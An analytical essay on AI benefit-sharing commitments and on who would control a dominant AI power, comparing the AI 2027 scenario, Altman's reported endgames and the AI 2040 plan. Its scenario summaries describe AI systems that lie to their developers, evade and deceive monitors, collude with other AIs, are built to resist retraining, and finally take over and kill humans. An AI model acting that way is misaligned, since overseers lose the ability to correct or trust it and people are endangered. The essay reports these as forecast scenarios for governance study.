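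Once companies learn who is ahead, they rarely prefer no clause to the one they signed. The leader may still want to renegotiate. It would here if the pledge were 100%, because it does better with a 65% pledge. Bova and colleagues conclude that an early clause is credible.

That conclusion covers the race, but not what happens afterwards. In the example, a leader that has won and avoided disaster gets 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't, and nothing in the model forces it to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become strong enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They hope that companies, with so much to gain, will look for credible ways to bind themselves.

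Doubts about payment reduce safety before anyone has won. In this model, if both companies think there is an even chance that the winner will pay, a 65% pledge works like a pledge of about 33%, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 100% to about 55%. The illustrative Windfall Clause rates would take 34% of a company's profits if those profits equaled a fifth of world output. A pledge of that size would also give about a 55% chance in the model, even if both companies were sure of payment.

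A company far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause, which in this example means a lead of at least 0.5, can only lose by signing one. So the company most likely to become dominant may be the least willing to sign once it knows its position, which is a good reason to ask companies to sign early. The model also assumes a single winner, a disaster that hurts everyone equally, and companies that aren't backed by governments. Bova and colleagues suggest extending it to several winners and to competitors other than companies.

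### What to check

A promise to share is easier to trust when keeping it depends less on what the promisor wants later. Five questions cover most of what determines this, and it helps to ask them about several promises at once.

| | OpenAI's cap of 2019 | Alaska's oil fund | Anthropic's fund | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the assets already transferred? | No, only profits above the caps, if any | Yes, but not future dividends | Yes, to a company that Anthropic owns | No |
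| Who votes them? | The nonprofit's board controlled the company | State-appointed trustees | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can sue? | Attorneys general, and perhaps donors | Residents, who lost over the dividend | Undisclosed | The organisation due to receive the money |
| Who can amend the terms? | OpenAI, with its investors and the attorneys general | Voters for the capital, legislators for the dividend | Anthropic | Both parties to the contract |
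| Does enforcement rest on a force the promisor controls? | Not while the state is stronger than OpenAI | Partly, but federal courts and police are outside Alaska's control | Not while the state is stronger than Anthropic | Not while the state is stronger than the signer |

Assets that have already changed hands can be worth more than a larger promise that may fail. If a company's profits reached a fifth of world output, the Windfall Clause would take 34% of them, but even then it would beat a completely safe 5% stake only if the chance of payment were above about 15%. A transfer to a body that the promisor owns, like Anthropic's fund, hardly counts, because the promisor still decides when the money goes out.

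Votes matter because they let recipients defend the rest of the terms. Without votes, recipients could own 20% of a company and still receive nothing because its directors spend all the profits on research. In selectorate theory, a leader pays the people whose support she needs, and the power to vote directors out is one way for recipients to become people whose support is needed.

The right to sue should belong to someone who can afford to use it and isn't a competitor or a friend of the company. It would help if the agreement named that person, required the fund to pay the legal costs, and started the time limit for suing only when the company disclosed a change. Amendments should need the consent of someone who would lose from them. When OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits, the investors whose consent it needed stood to gain.

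How much the other answers matter depends on who controls force. Courts can hold a company to a contract as long as police will enforce the judgment and the company can't stop them. Police who rely on the company's AI may be unable to enforce it. A dominant government would be even harder to hold to a promise, since it would be promising to let its own courts give orders to its own forces. Norwegians and Alaskans could count on officials who would obey a judge. With automated forces, an assessor would have to find out whose orders the machines follow when a court rules against the people who paid for them.

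## Three scenarios assessed

In 2025 a group of forecasters published a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In one of its two endings, a committee of executives and officials directs the world's dominant power. In October 2026 Sam Altman reportedly described to OpenAI's staff three possible endgames for AI, two of which would also leave a single power in charge.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

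*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails by a few months. Kokotajlo and colleagues intended it as a forecast, not advice, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

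In the story, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's best model may be working against the company. The White House puts officials on an Oversight Committee alongside the company's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after intense protests from employees. The committee then votes six to four on whether to keep using the model, and in the "slowdown" ending the majority votes for caution. Researchers find proof that the model has been lying, shut it down and build a more transparent one.

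This ends OpenBrain's lead, so the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five closest American competitors and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The competitors' leaders accept this because they get places in the merged project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

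Two rules protect the members from one another. The full committee has to approve any change to the document that specifies the AI's goals and whose orders it follows. Every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of what anyone asks the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly use these models to plot against the others.

If ordinary orders need a majority, as the six-to-four vote suggests, six people can direct a committee of ten, and eleven can direct a committee of twenty. Hardly anyone else could effectively refuse an order. The employees save the chief executive in October 2027, but by the following spring they mostly sit at their screens while the AI explains its work to them. Soldiers could still occupy the data centres until the robots that run on the same AI become stronger than the human army. If the committee kept its power, fewer than 25 people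 would control the future, an outcome to which nonplus gives a 23% chance.

Ordinary people do well materially. Basic income and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries, and many diseases become curable. Owners of AI shares become far richer than everyone else. Nearly all government revenue comes from AI companies. Most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a surveillance system that is mostly used against real crime. When OpenBrain first releases a superhuman model to the public, it secretly instructs the model to improve people's opinion of AI.

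The committee gives both parties equal use of its AI in the 2028 election, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. When voters ask who controls the AI, the vice-president mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take over. The vice-president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election. By 2030 the AI has helped protesters overthrow China's government, and countries are joining a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

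The one promise in the story with strong enforcement goes to an AI rather than to ordinary people. DeepCent's AI, which doesn't care about China, secretly offers OpenBrain's AI a deal to divide the resources of space between them. OpenBrain's AI reports the offer to the White House. The two systems then design a successor that puts their treaty above any later order or attempt at retraining, and chips that can run only that successor. Nobody creates similar enforcement for the basic income. A government that can bind its machines to respect an AI's property in space could also bind them to pay every citizen. The committee never gets that far, because its members avoid deciding whether the AI should serve all humans, only Americans, or a compromise among themselves.

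### Altman's three endgames

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported on 19 October 2026 that Altman had told employees the week before about three proposals the industry had discussed. Its sources were two unnamed people who knew what he said. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarises the proposals.

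Altman reportedly favours an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another scenario is a joint project, in which the main AI companies would merge, or channel their research through one international consortium, which would supply its models to the participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who suggested something like it about ten years ago. He named the third scenario the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one developer's AI learns to improve itself, and the developer uses the resulting wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said. According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese account of the report, he included this plan only for completeness. Some employees took it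 as a dig at Anthropic.

The single developer might not need sabotage to take its rivals' chips. Suppose a rival can earn $5 an hour from a chip, while the leader, with much better AI, can earn $20. If the leader offers to rent the chip for $6, it keeps $14, and any rival that matched the offer would lose money. As old rental contracts expired, most of the chips would move to the leader. But competition authorities could intervene, and chipmakers have a reason to keep several customers, since a lone buyer could push their prices down. In *AI 2027* the president achieves much the same result by decree, except that the company leaders who lose their chips get seats on the committee.

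If this developer were Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone would direct it. If it were Anthropic, the founders would probably direct it with their employees' support. If it were OpenAI, Altman would direct it, unless the Foundation's directors were willing to dismiss him and the AI obeyed them.

In the joint project, control would depend largely on whether the participating countries voted or only received models. If they only received models, the leaders of the merged companies would run the project, much like the committee in *AI 2027* but without the officials. If governments voted, the voting rules would determine who controlled it. Under Forethought's draft treaty, for instance, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone.

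Several developers would survive under the inspection body. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) explains that companies could continue their research but would have to accept checks and safety limits once their models passed certain levels of ability. Altman and two colleagues proposed such a body in 2023, with the power to inspect systems, demand audits and track the use of computing and energy. In a June 2026 post, he and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that an international organisation should eventually be able to coordinate a slowdown, according to 赵's *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would support independent evaluators working inside each company, but they disagree about whether it should test models itself.

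Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI has to decide within a year which path to promote, and that it can't let its competitors gain on it in the meantime. The inspection body and the joint project both need companies or governments to coordinate, but a company can pursue the remaining path alone. If every leading company keeps racing while it waits for an agreement, the plan Altman calls terrible could happen without anyone choosing it.

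### The comparison

Altman only sketches his endgames, so the answers for them below rely on how the leading companies work today and on the draft treaties for joint projects.

| | *AI 2027* committee | One developer | Joint project | Inspection body, several developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives orders | A majority of 10 to 20 executives and officials | The chief executive | The project's board, with the technical managers in charge from day to day | Each company's leaders |
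| Who can refuse | Half of the members | Directors, if the AI obeys them, and the home government early on | A blocking group of members | Inspectors, governments and customers, who can go elsewhere |
| Size of the controlling group | About 6 to 11 | From one to about ten | From one country's leaders to several governments | Several separate groups, each about as small as a single developer's |
| Who gains by default | AI investors, and Americans through taxes | Shareholders | The merged companies' owners and the member countries | Shareholders of several companies, and customers through lower prices |
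| Sharing rule | Basic income and foreign aid, as the government chooses | None reported | Models for members, with no reported rule about money | None reported |
| Could anyone enforce it? | Voters, for as long as the committee respects elections | Only if the company gave assets away before it became dominant | Members, while the project still needs them | Courts and tax offices, while governments are stronger than every developer |

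The committee and the single developer could have controlling groups of nearly the same size, but the committee has an advantage. Its members come from rival companies and the government, so they have different interests and reasons to watch one another, which ten colleagues who built a company together might lack. However, only the members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs, so Congress, the courts and the press would learn of a plan to cancel an election only if someone with access told them.

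Joining a joint project doesn't guarantee a say in it. A member country that received models but had no vote would be a customer, and the project could cut it off.

### One power, different controllers

If one chief executive directs a single dominant AI power, an electrician in Ohio and a farmer in Malawi both depend on what that person wants. They might live very well or get nothing.

If the *AI 2027* committee directs the AI, the electrician has an income and a vote, but her vote matters only if the committee lets the winners govern. If Congress directs it, she can help remove politicians who cut her payments. The farmer gains less from the move from the committee to Congress because she can't vote in American elections. A joint project would help her if Malawi had a vote in it, or if she had a legal right to payments that a court could enforce. A generous chief executive might still pay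 her more than Congress or a joint project would.

Kokotajlo and colleagues run a version of this test in an appendix about what happens after the story ends. They argue that the committee can't control the AI for ever while leaving democracy alone, because people would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand it back. The committee might then surrender control to Congress if a member exposed a plot, or if the committee split, since the AI would no longer work for only one side and Congress would have real influence. It might instead keep its power and expel members who objected. Some members might fear that in a more open system superintelligent investigators would uncover crimes they committed on the way up. The forecasters consider both outcomes plausible and think the struggle would probably be over by 2028, before the public knew about it.

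In 2030 the electrician would notice little difference between these outcomes. She would have the same income, medicines and adviser on her phone. The difference would matter if the people in charge wanted to stop paying her or if she wanted to protest, because she would have recourse under Congress but not under a permanent committee.

### A second power

In this scenario, the committee in Washington still directs one power, and a similar committee directs an equally strong one in China. The electrician might not be able to move from one to the other. Countries have often welcomed immigrants because they needed workers, and a power whose machines do all the work might not want her. If people can't leave, neither power has to treat them well to keep them from moving to the other.

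Competition could also put a power that shares its output at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally large economies run on machines. One reinvests all its output and doubles in size every year. The other gives its people a tenth of its output and grows by 90% a year. After ten years the first has grown about 1,020-fold and the second about 610-fold. If the second gave away only 1%, it would be about 5% smaller than its rival after ten years. Both sides could therefore afford a modest income for everybody even in a race, but the race gives neither a reason to offer more.

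The race also makes people less safe. In *AI 2027*, researchers beg for more time before building superintelligence, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. China considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

Some invented numbers show what the comparison depends on. Suppose the electrician has a 50% chance of a free and comfortable life over the next 30 years under the committee alone. Moving control to Congress raises it to 75%. Adding a second committee-run power instead raises it to 60%, because each side wants to look better than the other, but a 10% risk of a war that ruins both cuts it to 54%. To match the move to Congress, the second power would have to raise her chance above 83% before counting the risk of war. Someone who expects two machine-run powers to compete hard for people's loyalty could believe that, but they would have to explain why either power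 would need it.

For a citizen of the dominant country, changing who controls the power probably matters more than adding a second power with the same kind of rulers. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers weak support for this. Two variables define its scenarios, and one is whether a single actor dominates AI development, yet each scenario has two very different endings. The writers chose those endings, so this is evidence about what they find plausible, not about what would happen.

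The comparison is inconclusive for the farmer in Malawi. Moving control from a committee to Congress may do nothing for her, while a second power would give her government another place to seek help. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help Egypt pay for the Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later lent money for it. But Egypt had that option because both powers wanted allies, and a power that could disable an enemy's weapons by itself might not need allies.

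The comparison also has a different result for companies that still obey the law. A second company selling the same AI could bring prices down sharply, which might help the electrician more than a better board of directors at the first company would. But she would benefit only if she had an income and the government were stronger than both companies.

Adding a second power may also inevitably change who controls the first. A government that faces an equal rival has a good excuse for secrecy and for merging its companies, as the president does in *AI 2027*. Even with two powers in the world, fewer people could then be in charge of the one that governs the electrician.

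### If alignment fails

All of this assumes that AI does what the people in charge of it intend. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* begins with the same committee meeting, but this time the members vote six to four to keep using the suspect model, so two changed votes would have led to the other ending.

The model designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect the model's own interests. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop it, and ensures that none appears. Other AI systems monitor it, but the more capable ones cooperate with it and the rest can't follow what it does. Soon most senior officials depend on its advice. The committee's ten members still have the right to approve major decisions, so they would appear to be in control, but they nearly always approve what Agent-5 recommends and none of them could stop it.

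A second power doesn't prevent disaster in this scenario. America and China agree to end their arms race by replacing their AI systems with a new one that is supposed to care about both countries, but the two existing systems have made a deal with each other, and the new one serves those systems instead. For a while people have a luxurious basic income, cures for most diseases and no poverty. In mid-2030 the AI decides that humans are in the way of its factories and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

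No one could have told the two endings apart in 2029 by comparing living standards, or by checking whether elections were still held and payments arrived on time. Once the AI has its own aims, there may be no human controlling group, and a sharing rule lasts only as long as the AI finds it useful.

But who controls the AI and who shares its gains both matter before that point. The committee chose whether to keep using a model that its own researchers distrusted, and some of its members ran the company that would profit. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' fears changed the result. A committee with more members who had nothing to gain from the race might have been more likely to stop, so who controls an AI project can affect whether it stays under human control.

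### The same group's recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both of the earlier scenario's endings. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* are among the plan's six authors. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could presumably destroy the other's data centres if it broke the deal.

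In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government makes AI safer by merging the companies, which leaves a committee of 10 to 20 people in charge, whereas in the *AI 2040* plan governments spread AI out so that no such group exists. AI Futures Project has also become more pessimistic about *AI 2027*. The 2025 appendix left open whether the committee would give up its power, but AI Futures Project now summarises the forecast as either extinction or irreversible concentration of power. It says that even if companies aligned their AI, one person or a tiny group would control the only superintelligences for some months, and some of the options those systems offered would amount to taking over the world.

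This is a serious challenge to treating the number of powers and who controls them as separate questions, because here having more powers is meant to prevent control by a few. The plan also relies on openness. The log rule in *AI 2027* lets only committee members and their staff see what the others are doing. In *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should publish "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework". Dozens of secretive companies, each run by a chief executive nobody could remove, would be much less reassuring.

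Plan A would also make the US and Chinese governments very powerful. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped write the new plan, describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the central part of the plan. If Washington and Beijing could enforce limits on every company in the world, and agreed to use that power for themselves, they would together be a dominant power. Their distrust of each other is the plan's best protection against this, but it could also break the deal.

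The plan includes a Citizen's Dividend. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s and the average person's real wealth grows about as much. Since the population hardly changes, the average would rise that much even if one person owned everything, so the size of the dividend matters far more to most people than the growth does.

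The same reader asks why the US government doesn't simply take over the AI companies in the scenario, since voters dislike them and the law provides ways to do it. He doubts that a deal with China could leave such dangerous technology in private hands. If he is right, a few government projects would replace dozens of companies, and control would depend on which officials ran them. Publishing the research would then matter even more, and a government that had just taken over the companies would have more power to prevent that.
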